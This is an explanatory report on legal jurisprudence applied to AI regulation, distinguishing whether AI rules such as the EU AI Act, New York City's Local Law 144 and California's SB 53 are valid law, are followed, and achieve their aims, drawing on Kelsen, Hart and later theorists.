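# Legal validity, effectiveness and compliance in AI regulation

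## Whether an AI rule is law, is followed and works

AI regulation is the set of rules that governments, and sometimes companies, set for developing and using artificial intelligence. Until about 2020 it consisted mostly of principles and guidelines. Since then legislatures have passed binding laws on hiring software, on the largest AI models and, in the European Union, on many kinds of AI systems. Whether a rule is law, whether companies follow it and whether it works are separate questions that people easily confuse. A rule can be law even if hardly anyone follows it, and companies can comply fully with a rule without reducing the harm it was meant to prevent.

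Legal theorists use different words for whether a rule is law, whether it is followed and whether it works. A rule has *validity* if someone with the power to make it did so in the way the legal system requires, and nobody has repealed it. Its *efficacy* is how far the people it binds follow it or, when they break it, officials apply it. Its *effectiveness* is how far it achieves what its makers wanted. Authors use these words in conflicting ways.

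### A speed limit

Suppose a town council lowers the speed limit on its main street from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. National traffic law gives the council that power, and the council votes in the proper form, publishes the decision and puts up signs. The new limit is therefore valid. If the decision gives bus companies until January to change their timetables, the limit is valid for buses too but not yet *applicable* to them, because they don't have to obey it until then.

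Drivers may take little notice. A detector beside the road might show six cars in ten going faster than 30, which is poor efficacy as far as the drivers are concerned. The police may fine a great many of those drivers or none of them, and that matters as well, because efficacy includes what officials do about a breach. None of this makes the limit any less the product of a proper vote. (Legal theorists do dispute whether a rule that everybody ignores for long enough stops being law.)

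The council wanted fewer injuries, and the limit may or may not achieve that. Injuries might fall because cars travel more slowly. They might stay the same because most collisions happen at a blind junction where traffic already moves slowly. Or they might fall only because a bypass opened in the same month and took away half the traffic. A drop in injuries therefore doesn't show that the limit was effective unless there is also evidence that the limit caused it.

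Suppose a resident of a side street paints "20" on a board and nails it to a tree. The board has no legal standing, but drivers may still slow down for it, and children may be safer.

Three more terms distinguish drivers who keep below 30 for different reasons. A driver stuck in a jam who never saw the sign shows *conformity*, because the behaviour matches the rule, though only by accident. One who sees the sign and brakes for fear of a camera shows *compliance*, which means knowing of a rule and doing what it requires, from any motive. *Obedience* is narrower and means doing what the rule requires because it is the law, as when a driver keeps to 30 on an empty road at night for that reason. A roadside detector records the same reading for all three. A *compliance rate* usually means the share of cases covered by a duty in which someone met it, so outsiders who measure it are mostly counting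 conformity.

### The AI rules used as examples

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, sorts AI systems by risk. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams, remain legal but are subject to duties. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

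The Act sets separate duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, its term for models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises all these providers, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. A *code of practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in 2025, describes ways to meet the duties on general-purpose models. Providers can choose not to sign the code, but they must still meet the duties. Parts of the Act take effect on different dates. The ban on "nudification" apps, for instance, applies only from December 2026. The Commission says the Act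 aims to foster trustworthy AI in Europe, which is much harder to observe than a fall in road injuries.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is far narrower. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in scoring or screening applicants for a job or promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of public answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge of the law, explains the duties. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The law does not make the vendor that built the software responsible for the audit.

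*Null Compliance* (2024), an early field study of New York City's Local Law 144, lists penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day and describes enforcement as driven by complaints. The enforcing agency has since become more assertive. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client warning from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency's budget and staff have grown and advises companies to review their hiring tools, though the powers it describes come mainly from the city's consumer protection law.

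The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) states that the purpose of Local Law 144 is to combat discrimination in hiring. Publishing the audits is supposed to help job seekers avoid biased tools, which would give employers and vendors a reason to choose fairer ones. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law requires no particular action on the results of an audit. An employer could comply with Local Law 144 while using a tool that strongly favours one group, and would risk liability only under older laws against discrimination.

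California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, binds *frontier developers*, the companies that train models with the largest amounts of computing power. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The developers with the highest revenues must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies.

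Some of the best-known AI rules are not law. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made promises to the White House about testing and securing their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would judge and handle severe risks. No legislature enacted these promises, and no regulator has the task of enforcing them as such. Whether the companies keep them and whether they work are still open questions.

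US export controls on AI chips, by contrast, are binding law aimed at hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to export the most advanced chips to China and certain other countries, and the rules also apply to people who resell the chips from a third country. Violators risk fines, the loss of their right to export and, if they acted wilfully, prison. The government's stated aim is to keep the chips from strengthening rival militaries. Compliance is hard to measure because it requires an estimate of smuggling, which smugglers hide. Local Law 144 requires publication on a website, so outsiders can at least check whether the required material is there.

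### One German word and several English ones

Readers who turn from these laws to the theory may soon find its terms confusing. Much of the theory goes back to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973), who wrote of the *Wirksamkeit* of a norm, which is roughly a rule. *Efficacy as a Condition of Validity in Kelsen’s General Theory of Norms* (Burazin, 2021) quotes his definition, under which a norm has *Wirksamkeit* "if it is actually observed, and when not observed, then applied". A speed limit of 30 therefore has *Wirksamkeit* if drivers keep to it, or if many do not but the police and courts penalise most of those who speed. Kelsen did not ask why people observe a norm, and he accepted that it need only be observed or applied "by and large".

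Kelsen's works in English use two words for this idea. Rabanos (2025), in *On Force, Effectiveness, and Law in Kelsen*, points out that the English text of *General Theory of Law and State* has "efficacy" where that of *General Theory of Norms* has "effectiveness", and treats the two as synonyms. Burazin prefers "efficacy" because most English-language legal philosophers do. A third word appears in an English abstract, where an essay by the Argentine philosopher Eugenio Bulygin with *Wirksamkeit* in its German title is called *The Notion of Efficacity*. Some writers also define the idea more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Pure Theory of Law* explains efficacy as a norm's being generally followed by the population, and leaves officials out of the definition.

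Writers do not always use these terms as synonyms. Sociologists of law wanted a word for whether a rule achieves its aim, which Kelsen's term does not cover, and some of them chose "efficacy". *The Sociology of Law and Empirical Research* (Bettini, 1985) uses "effectivity" for the respect people show a rule and "efficacy" for the rule's capacity to achieve its aim. In Bettini's example, everyone might respect a criminal law on currency dealings, yet the law might still fail to rescue the economy as intended. According to a footnote in the article, Bettini had used the terms differently in a book published two years earlier, pairing "efficacy" with "effectivity" and using "efficiency" and "functionalism" for achieving the aim.

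The legal philosopher Giovanni Tuzet makes much the same distinction in *Effectiveness, Efficacy, Efficiency*, but reverses the terms defined at the head of this section. He uses "effectiveness" for compliance by citizens or application by officials, and "efficacy" for the achievement of a purpose. The sentence "Local Law 144 is efficacious" could therefore easily be true in one vocabulary and false in the other. In Burazin's it would mean that employers carry out and publish their audits, or that the city penalises those who do not, while in Tuzet's it would mean that hiring has become less discriminatory.

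| Work | Word for being followed or applied | Word for reaching the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Kelsen, *General Theory of Law and State*, in English | efficacy | – |
| Kelsen, *General Theory of Norms*, in English | effectiveness | – |
| Bettini | effectivity | efficacy |
| Tuzet | effectiveness | efficacy |
| Usage from here on | efficacy | effectiveness |

The choice in the last row follows legal philosophers on "efficacy" and specialists in legislative drafting on "effectiveness". The second use also fits everyday English, in which an effective medicine is one that cures. "Effectiveness" is a loose term even among drafting specialists. *Making Legislative Effectiveness an Operational Concept* (2018) ranks it among the vaguest in the legal vocabulary, and ties it to how well a law's objectives, content, context and results fit together. From here on, "efficacy" never refers to reaching an aim,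 whichever word a cited author used.

The wording of official documents also has to be translated into this report's terms. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 and concluded that it was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists faults including poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of whether employers complied. Because these are failures by officials to apply the law, the Comptroller found what this report calls a weakness in efficacy. These faults do not show whether hiring in New York has become fairer.

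### Indicators and thresholds

Nobody can watch every driver or sit in on every hiring decision, so people measure efficacy or effectiveness with *indicators*, observable quantities that stand for something they cannot observe directly. The share of cars that pass the detector at more than 30 is an indicator of how far drivers follow the limit. The number of speeding fines is a poor indicator on its own, because it rises both when drivers speed more and when the police work harder. A single road safety score that combines speeds, fines and injuries is a *composite indicator*.

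An audit summary on an employer's website is good evidence that the employer has met Local Law 144's duty to publish one. A missing summary is harder to interpret, because the employer may not use any hiring software that the law covers. *Null Compliance* coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. The denominator of a compliance rate is the *in-scope population*, meaning everyone whom the duty binds, and it may be impossible to tell from outside who belongs to it.

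A threshold is a number at which the legal or practical answer changes. There are two kinds. The 30 on the road sign is a *pass threshold*, which separates acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct. If the council's rule covered only vehicles heavier than 3.5 tonnes, that weight would be a *scope threshold*, which determines whom or what a rule covers. A small car travelling at 40 would not break that rule, because the rule would not apply to it. SB 53 uses scope thresholds for computing power and revenue.

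The four-fifths rule is a well-known pass threshold in American employment practice, used as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women for interviews. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an *impact ratio* of 0.75. That is below four-fifths, or 0.8, so under the rule there is a presumption that the tool may be disadvantaging women, and reason to investigate further. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum.

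The impact ratio is also an indicator, and it may not capture every kind of bias. Audits under Local Law 144 cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, so a tool that rejected every applicant over fifty could still produce ratios that show no disparity. Whether an indicator measures what its users take it to measure is a question of *construct validity*. This is unrelated to legal validity, so a law that relies on a misleading indicator can still be legally valid.

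## What makes an AI rule legally valid

If a council sign and a resident's painted board each show a speed limit, only the council's is law. Two explanations of this difference have dominated legal philosophy since the middle of the twentieth century, one from Hans Kelsen and the other from the English philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1907–1992). Both were legal positivists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* defines positivism as the thesis that the existence and content of law depend on social facts and not on its merits, so being wise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to be law.

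### Kelsen's chain and Hart's tests

According to *The Pure Theory of Law*, Kelsen held that when people meet in a hall, argue over a document and vote by raising their hands, they make law only because another legal rule gives their actions that meaning. A rule is valid if and only if somebody made it in the way that a higher valid rule authorises. California's SB 53 is law because the state's constitution empowers the legislature to pass such acts, and that constitution gets its authority from the Constitution of the United States.

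The chain ends there because no higher legal rule authorised the US Constitution. Kelsen did not think the Constitution was valid because Americans obey it, since he agreed with David Hume that statements about what people do can never establish what they ought to do. Anyone who treats American law as binding must therefore presuppose a *basic norm*, roughly that people ought to obey the original constitution. They can do so without approving of the law. Kelsen remarked that even an anarchist, as a law professor, could describe the law as a system of valid norms.

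Hart thought the final source of legal validity was less mysterious. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he traces the validity of an Oxfordshire by-law. The by-law is valid because a minister's order gave the county council power to make it. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister power to make it, and the statute is valid because English courts treat whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts as law. Hart called this last standard the *rule of recognition*. It contains the tests that judges and other officials actually use to identify the law of their system, and a rule is valid if it passes all of them.

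The rule of recognition itself is neither valid nor invalid. Hart compared the question of its validity to asking whether the metre bar in Paris, then the ultimate test of every measurement in metres, was itself correct. One can still ask the factual question of whether officials use the rule and the evaluative question of whether it is a good one.

Kelsen's and Hart's accounts give the same answer about whether an ordinary by-law is valid. They differ over what the legal system ultimately rests on, which is a presupposed basic norm for Kelsen and a practice among officials for Hart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Canada to show why this matters. The British Parliament lawfully created the Canadian Constitution of 1982, so on Kelsen's account Canadian and English law should form one system under one basic norm. Yet if Britain tried to repeal the Canadian constitution today,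 the repeal would have no legal effect in Canada. Hart's account easily explains this, because Canadian officials no longer look to the British Parliament to determine what their law is.

### Why validity does not come in degrees

Validity is a yes-or-no matter on both Kelsen's and Hart's accounts. Kelsen's condition has the form "if and only if", and Hart requires a rule to pass every test, so a regulation that needed two votes and got one is invalid. People may be unsure whether a rule is valid, but their doubt is about which answer is right. A court may strike out one article of a law and leave the rest standing, but each article is still either valid or invalid. Neither Kelsen nor Hart supplies a scale for validity, so anyone who wants to average it with other quantities into a composite score would first have to find one.

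Some theorists think a valid rule needs more than proper enactment. After 1945 the German jurist Gustav Radbruch argued that extremely unjust statutes, including some from the Nazi period, had never been law. The German philosopher Robert Alexy defends a version of this view, in which a full concept of law combines proper enactment, social efficacy and correctness of content. Since injustice comes in degrees, he denies legal validity only to extremely unjust rules. A duty to publish a summary of training data is far from extremely unjust, so this test would not invalidate it.

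The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio also wrote about justice, validity and efficacy together but kept them distinct, although readers sometimes think he made all three part of validity. Petruceli compares Bobbio's theory with Kelsen's and concludes that the three criteria are close to one another but independent. A rule may therefore be valid but unjust, or just but widely ignored.

The law itself can also contain standards of justice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul EU legislation that violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so an EU rule must respect those rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added a ban on "nudification" apps to the AI Act, was plainly drafted with this test in mind. Its recitals defend the ban as a justified and proportionate limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Positivists disagree about whether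 such a test makes morality a condition of legal validity. Adams argues in *Criteria of Validity* that this dispute obscures a more basic point, that a legal system's criteria of validity are formal, not substantive.

### Following one duty upwards

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of training data. A provider might ask why it should comply.

Article 53 gets its legal validity from the AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of law, records that the European Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 13 June 2024, and lists it as in force. Their power to make it comes from the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties. Article 114 of the treaty lets them harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market, and Article 16 covers personal data. They also had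 to follow the treaty's procedure, under which Parliament and Council must agree on a text that the Commission has proposed.

In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU directive against tobacco advertising because the treaty article on the internal market was not broad enough to authorize it, even though the directive had passed every vote. If the Court reached the same conclusion about the AI Act, Article 53 would become invalid along with the rest of the Act, no matter how many providers had already published the summaries it requires.

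The regulation rests on the treaties, which the member states signed and ratified, each under its own constitution. In Kelsen's theory, the chain of validity could continue from the treaties into 27 national constitutions, each with its own basic norm, or into international law, which requires states to keep their treaties. Kelsen considered whether every national legal system might derive its validity from a single basic norm of international law, though *The Pure Theory of Law* describes that conclusion as uncomfortable for him. Tracing validity to the national constitutions runs into the Canadian problem, because the Court of Justice treats EU law as a legal order of its own and not as a branch of 27 others.

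Hart looks at what judges do. The Court of Justice and the national courts use the treaties to identify EU law, which settles the matter for nearly every purpose. The courts do not agree completely, though. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, reserves the right to refuse EU acts that clearly exceed the powers the treaties grant. Hart accepted that questions about the exact content of a rule of recognition may have no determinate answer. This uncertainty would do little to help a provider that has failed to publish its summary, because it concerns who finally decides the limits of EU power, not whether providers must publish anything.

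### Adopted, in force, applicable, enforceable

A duty can be legally valid before it binds anyone. The EU published the AI Act in its *Official Journal* on 12 July 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The whole Act became part of EU law that day, but hardly any company had to do anything yet because the Act's duties apply in stages. For some duties, the power to impose fines begins after the duty itself applies.

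| Duty | In force since | Applies from | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 1 August 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including Article 53 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems by use, such as hiring software | 1 August 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
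| High-risk systems in regulated products | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

For a year, a provider that published no summary for a new model was breaking an applicable duty, but the Commission could not fine it. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Whether the Commission uses its new power to fine is a matter of efficacy.

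The last two rows changed in 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for high-risk products. An amendment postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. Its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the reason. The amendment appeared in the *Official Journal* on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, six days before the duties on high-risk uses were due to apply. The timing mattered because the dates were part of the Act, so only another valid EU law could change them, and the duties would have remained in place even if the Commission had promised not to enforce them.

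Because the change came so late, many guides to the Act are out of date, and some still state that the high-risk duties began in August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page from an independent information service, notes that since 27 July the Act has differed from the text that most guidance describes. The *Official Journal* confirms that the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Official bodies also confuse entry into force with application. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the right dates but writes that the EU postponed the "entry into force" of the high-risk provisions. Those provisions have been in force since 2024, and the EU postponed only their application. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading the amendment as a general pause in European AI regulation.

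These distinctions affect how compliance is measured. A company that sells software for sorting job applications in December 2026 without meeting the high-risk requirements does not breach them, because they do not yet apply to any system. Once they do apply, a system already on the market will be exempt unless its design changes significantly. The European Union has now clarified that if one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. A researcher who calculated a compliance rate for 2028 using every hiring tool in use as the denominator would wrongly count many exempt tools as non-compliant.

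### Pledges, codes and standards

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 fail both tests of validity. No higher rule empowers sixteen companies to make law by signing a statement at a summit, and courts do not treat such statements as sources of law.

A valid rule can attach legal consequences to a promise. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the statute. Similarly, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the AI Office accept commitments from a company under investigation and make them binding by a formal decision, for the AI systems it supervises. A company that then breaks them risks a fine, or periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The commitments bind the company because the AI Office adopted a decision that the Act authorises,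 not because the company made them.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose models is harder to classify. The AI Act provides for such codes and lets providers rely on them, unlike summit pledges, to demonstrate compliance. The original Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" within the Union, but the 2026 amendment removed that power. The amendment's recitals describe the codes as having "limited legal effect" and providing no presumption of conformity. A provider that signs a code must still comply with Article 53.

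Harmonised standards carry more legal weight. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the *Official Journal* lists such a standard, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This *presumption of conformity* shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which may still show that the system falls short. Providers may instead ignore the standard and prove compliance another way.

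A manufacturer is free to use its own methods instead of harmonised standards, but it may then have to pay for an outside inspection that a competitor avoids. Some EU product laws let manufacturers skip this inspection if they have applied the standards. For products containing high-risk AI, the amended AI Act keeps this option only where the standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems.

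Nobody is obliged to follow a harmonised standard, but the Court of Justice held in 2016 that such a standard forms part of EU law because EU legislation gives it legal effects. Kelsen's chain helps to separate these two points. The provision on presumed conformity is a valid rule of the AI Act and binds the authorities, while the standard supplies the technical content that the rule refers to. A provider who departs from the standard loses the presumption of conformity but has not necessarily broken any rule.

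### The American "voluntary framework"

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for advanced AI models. Under the framework, developers could ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified test of the model's ability to attack computer systems. They could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

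The text of the order places duties on agencies and none on developers. Section 5(c) also rules out any right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order if agencies held its model for longer than 30 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) read a leaked draft in May and, in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, described it as about as modest an intervention as the federal government could put on paper.

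Events in June changed how people read the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The models returned on 1 July. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it more widely only once the government agreed. The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it.

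Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that the Trump administration's steps together amount to a de facto licensing system, although no single step created one. He reasons that every developer saw what happened to Anthropic and will treat a government request as a condition of release. He had made this argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

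Conner's argument is persuasive about practice, but it does not show that developers have a legal duty to obtain approval. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute authorising it, and the order invokes none. Before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) had already cited this lack of authority in *Kicking the Tires* as a reason for a voluntary scheme. "De facto" is the right qualification because companies behave as if they need a licence, although no valid rule requires one.

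The government issued the letter to Anthropic, by contrast, as a binding order. Its legal basis was not public, but Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allow it to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. If so, the letter's validity depends on the regulations, theirs on the statute, and the statute's on the Constitution. The most doubtful step is whether giving people online access to a model counts as an "export" under the statute. These users never receive the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.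 According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the administration had also rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list in 2025. There is a serious case that the letter went beyond the statute. If it did, it was invalid, even though Anthropic obeyed it within hours.

### Whether validity is the right place to start

The American episode supports a broader objection, that the first question should be what companies respond to, and legal status can wait. Much of what steers AI companies consists of summit pledges, codes, standards and requests from officials, none of which is binding law. Axios describes a "shadow AI policy" in Washington, made up of interventions in single companies, with few published standards. OpenAI held back a model because the government asked it to. Someone who first looked for a valid rule would have found none and might have wrongly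 concluded that nothing was constraining the company.

A judge who calls a rule valid is giving part of the reason for a decision, not predicting one. Hart criticised theorists who took "this rule is valid" to mean that courts will probably enforce it. The likelihood of enforcement is still a sound basis for forecasting what a company will do next month.

Legal validity determines who may be sanctioned and for what. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to publish a summary of its training data but not for refusing to sign the code of practice. An American developer incurs no penalty under the June order for withholding its model from the government before release, but it can be punished for violating a valid export control.

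Validity also matters to the companies. Anthropic could have argued in court that the Commerce Department's letter had no basis in the statute, but OpenAI had no order to challenge because it had agreed to a request. Informal pressure can therefore be harder to resist than a binding command, which is why Conner wants Congress to provide for disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model.

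The share of providers that sign the code of practice measures participation in a voluntary scheme, not compliance with Article 53.

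## Whether a rule must be followed to be law

Companies can keep a pledge for years without turning it into law. The opposite case is a law that companies ignore. People call such a law a dead letter, and anyone who takes the phrase literally is relying on an argument with two premises:

1. A rule is legally valid only if it is efficacious.
2. Hardly anyone follows a certain AI duty, say a duty to publish bias audits.

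If both were true, the duty would not be law.

The second premise is not enough because efficacy also depends on officials, so the argument needs a duty that companies ignore and officials fail to apply. Such a duty is easy to imagine, given the State Comptroller's criticism of enforcement in New York. The first premise is harder to deal with because it resembles a view nearly all legal philosophers hold.

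### A condition on legal systems

The legal philosophers Joseph Raz and Hans Kelsen believe that a legal *system* must be efficacious to exist. Raz wrote that a legal system exists "if and only if it is in force". In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an extract from the 1960 edition of his *Pure Theory of Law*, Kelsen holds that a legal order is valid if people and officials "by and large" obey and apply its norms. He adds that the order does not lose its validity when a single norm loses its efficacy.

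In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart sees no necessary connection between a particular rule's validity and its efficacy. Efficacy matters for him when people disregard a whole system so completely, and for so long, that it has never taken hold or has died out. One of his examples is a White Russian who still claims property under Tsarist inheritance law. The claim is intelligible, and the rule was once valid, but its legal system no longer exists.

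Adams explains in *The Efficacy Condition* why a legal system needs efficacy when a single rule does not. Someone who says a drug is illegal presupposes a working legal system, just as someone who says "you are in check" presupposes a game of chess. One wrong move with a bishop does not end the game, but if a player ignores nearly every rule, at some point nobody is playing chess. Similarly, a motorway full of speeding drivers still has a speed limit, but a country where almost everyone had ignored almost every law for years would no longer have a working legal system.

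Requiring each rule to be efficacious would also give odd results for new laws. *The Pure Theory of Law* points out that a statute is valid as soon as the legislature enacts it, before anyone can comply. If every valid rule had to be efficacious, the AI Act's duties on hiring software, which do not apply yet, could not be law today, and it would be unclear how anyone could start following them as law. A rule also stays valid if it occasionally fails. In *General Theory of Law and State*, Kelsen considers a thief who escapes, and holds that the law against theft remains valid even though no judge can apply it to him.

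Santos Campos (2016), in *An Inquiry into a Normative Concept of Legal Efficacy*, goes further and treats a single norm as efficacious simply because it belongs to an efficacious system. An AI duty that every company ignored would still count as efficacious if it belonged to such a system. This definition may suit a theory of why law binds people, but it does not help to establish whether companies follow a particular rule.

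### Laws that fall into disuse

Some legal systems let a single rule lose its legal force through long disuse, under a doctrine called *desuetude*. Hart's theory allows for this, because the tests that officials use to identify law can include one that removes long-neglected rules. Scots law, for example, accepts desuetude for Acts of the pre-1707 Scottish Parliament. American courts mostly do not accept the doctrine. In 1953 the US Supreme Court held that laws from the 1870s forbidding restaurants in Washington to turn away Black customers were still enforceable, although the authorities had not enforced them for decades.

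On Hart's account, desuetude (the loss of legal validity through disuse) gives the dead-letter argument little support, because a neglected rule lapses only where the legal system provides for it. Adams adds that losing validity through disuse is quite different from having been valid because people complied.

Kelsen went further, writing in the 1960 text that a norm nobody ever obeys or applies is not regarded as valid, and that no statute can rule this effect out. According to Calvo Soler, who has studied disuse in Kelsen's theory, Kelsen thought desuetude was the only method of eliminating rules that had to exist in every legal system. This is hard to reconcile with the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia, on which an individual norm need not be effective to be valid. If Kelsen meant what he wrote in 1960, the dead-letter argument would succeed against an AI duty that nobody ever obeyed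 or applied, whatever the local law on desuetude.

Burazin examines how Kelsen treats the question in *General Theory of Norms*, published posthumously in 1979. Kelsen's example is a law that punishes the sale of alcohol with imprisonment. The law loses its validity if sellers resist it and officials also stop applying it. Resistance by sellers alone is not enough. Burazin thinks Kelsen's own account of efficacy implies something slightly different, that the law's validity depends on whether officials generally apply it when somebody breaks it, even if most sellers obey.

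Burazin finds that Kelsen gave little support for the claim that a rule loses its validity when it loses its efficacy. In his late book, Kelsen stipulates this without argument. In an earlier one, he made it depend on whether a country had adopted a certain principle of international law, but he never showed that any country had. Burazin also thinks it would be unreasonable for a legal system to adopt desuetude, because the system would order officials to apply valid rules while empowering them to abolish those rules by not applying them.

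On Burazin's reconstruction, the condition is much weaker. A rule made by legislation needs only the *possibility* of efficacy, so people must be able both to observe it and to break it. "Human beings are to live forever" fails because nobody can observe it, and "human beings are to die" fails because nobody can break it. A rule could also lose this possibility later, for instance if the state dissolved every court that might apply it. But as long as the legal system as a whole is largely efficacious, a rule that everyone has ignored for years remains valid, because people could still begin to follow it.

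AI rules would nearly always meet Kelsen's condition, including rules that engineers consider impossible to follow. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required the training data of high-risk systems to be free of errors and complete, while the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". Though the draft requirement was very demanding, Kelsen's condition would not have made it invalid, because an error-free dataset would not violate any law of nature.

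His late theory also distinguishes two stages in applying a general rule. The rule is only *conditionally valid* when the legislature makes it, and becomes *fully valid* for a particular case when a court accepts that it must apply the rule there. In Burazin's example, a law that murderers are to go to prison becomes fully valid for John once a court finds that John committed murder and directs itself to order his imprisonment. These stages are not degrees of validity by which one law could rank above another. If a judge refuses to apply the rule to John, it is still valid, and that judge or another can apply it in the next case.

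### How much is "by and large"?

A legal system as a whole must be efficacious "by and large", but there is no agreement on how much efficacy that requires. Santos Campos finds no undisputed way of counting compliance and no threshold that would suit every system. Raz doubted whether acts of compliance could be sensibly counted. Tamanaha (2021), in *Disruptive Implications of Legal Positivism's Social Efficacy Thesis*, notes that theorists have not settled how widespread conformity must be, which areas of law it must cover, whether it must include the whole population or only officials, and whether people must know the law they conform to. Researchers who answer these questions differently could get very different percentages for the same country.

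Santos Campos points out that statistics can show various degrees of efficacy, but that efficacy as a condition for the existence of law is either met or not. Even if efficacy were measured as a percentage, someone would still have to decide whether that percentage was high enough to meet the condition.

Kraevsky (2018), in *Evolution of the Concepts of Validity and Efficacy of Law*, explains that for Kelsen it must be possible for people to act differently from what the law requires. A legal order whose basic norm was "you ought to do what you want" would be pointless, because behaviour would always match it.

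Adams does not regard the missing number as a defect. Political philosophers cannot say exactly where legitimate government ends and illegitimate government begins, and he sees no reason to expect more precision here. Critics had complained that Kelsen's theory gave no way to determine whether a new legal system existed after an attempted revolution. Adams replies that there is often no clear answer. His defence is sound for his purpose, because the legal systems of the United States and the European Union are so far from the boundary that its vagueness does not make their existence doubtful.

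Ramsauer (2025), in *The Efficacy Problem*, offers a tentative test for efficacy. More than half of the areas of law that affect everyday public and private life must be more efficacious than not among the people they bind. Ramsauer names eight areas as examples, including criminal, contract, family and medical law. If those eight were the whole list, at least five would have to pass. Ramsauer makes the test deliberately undemanding to show that the usual view of efficacy faces problems even on a minimal reading. Applying the test would still require deciding where one area ends and another begins, and how to tell whether an area is more efficacious than not.

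Tamanaha and Adams disagree about a real borderline case, the islands of Yap in Micronesia, which the United States governed for years under a trusteeship. Yap had a legislature, a few judges and lawyers, and a complete legal code copied from American law. Few islanders knew what the code contained. The islanders settled many problems by traditional means, and most of the islands had no legal presence. In a 2001 book, Tamanaha concluded that Yap plainly had a state legal system although most people disregarded most of its rules, and that general obedience therefore cannot be necessary for law to exist.

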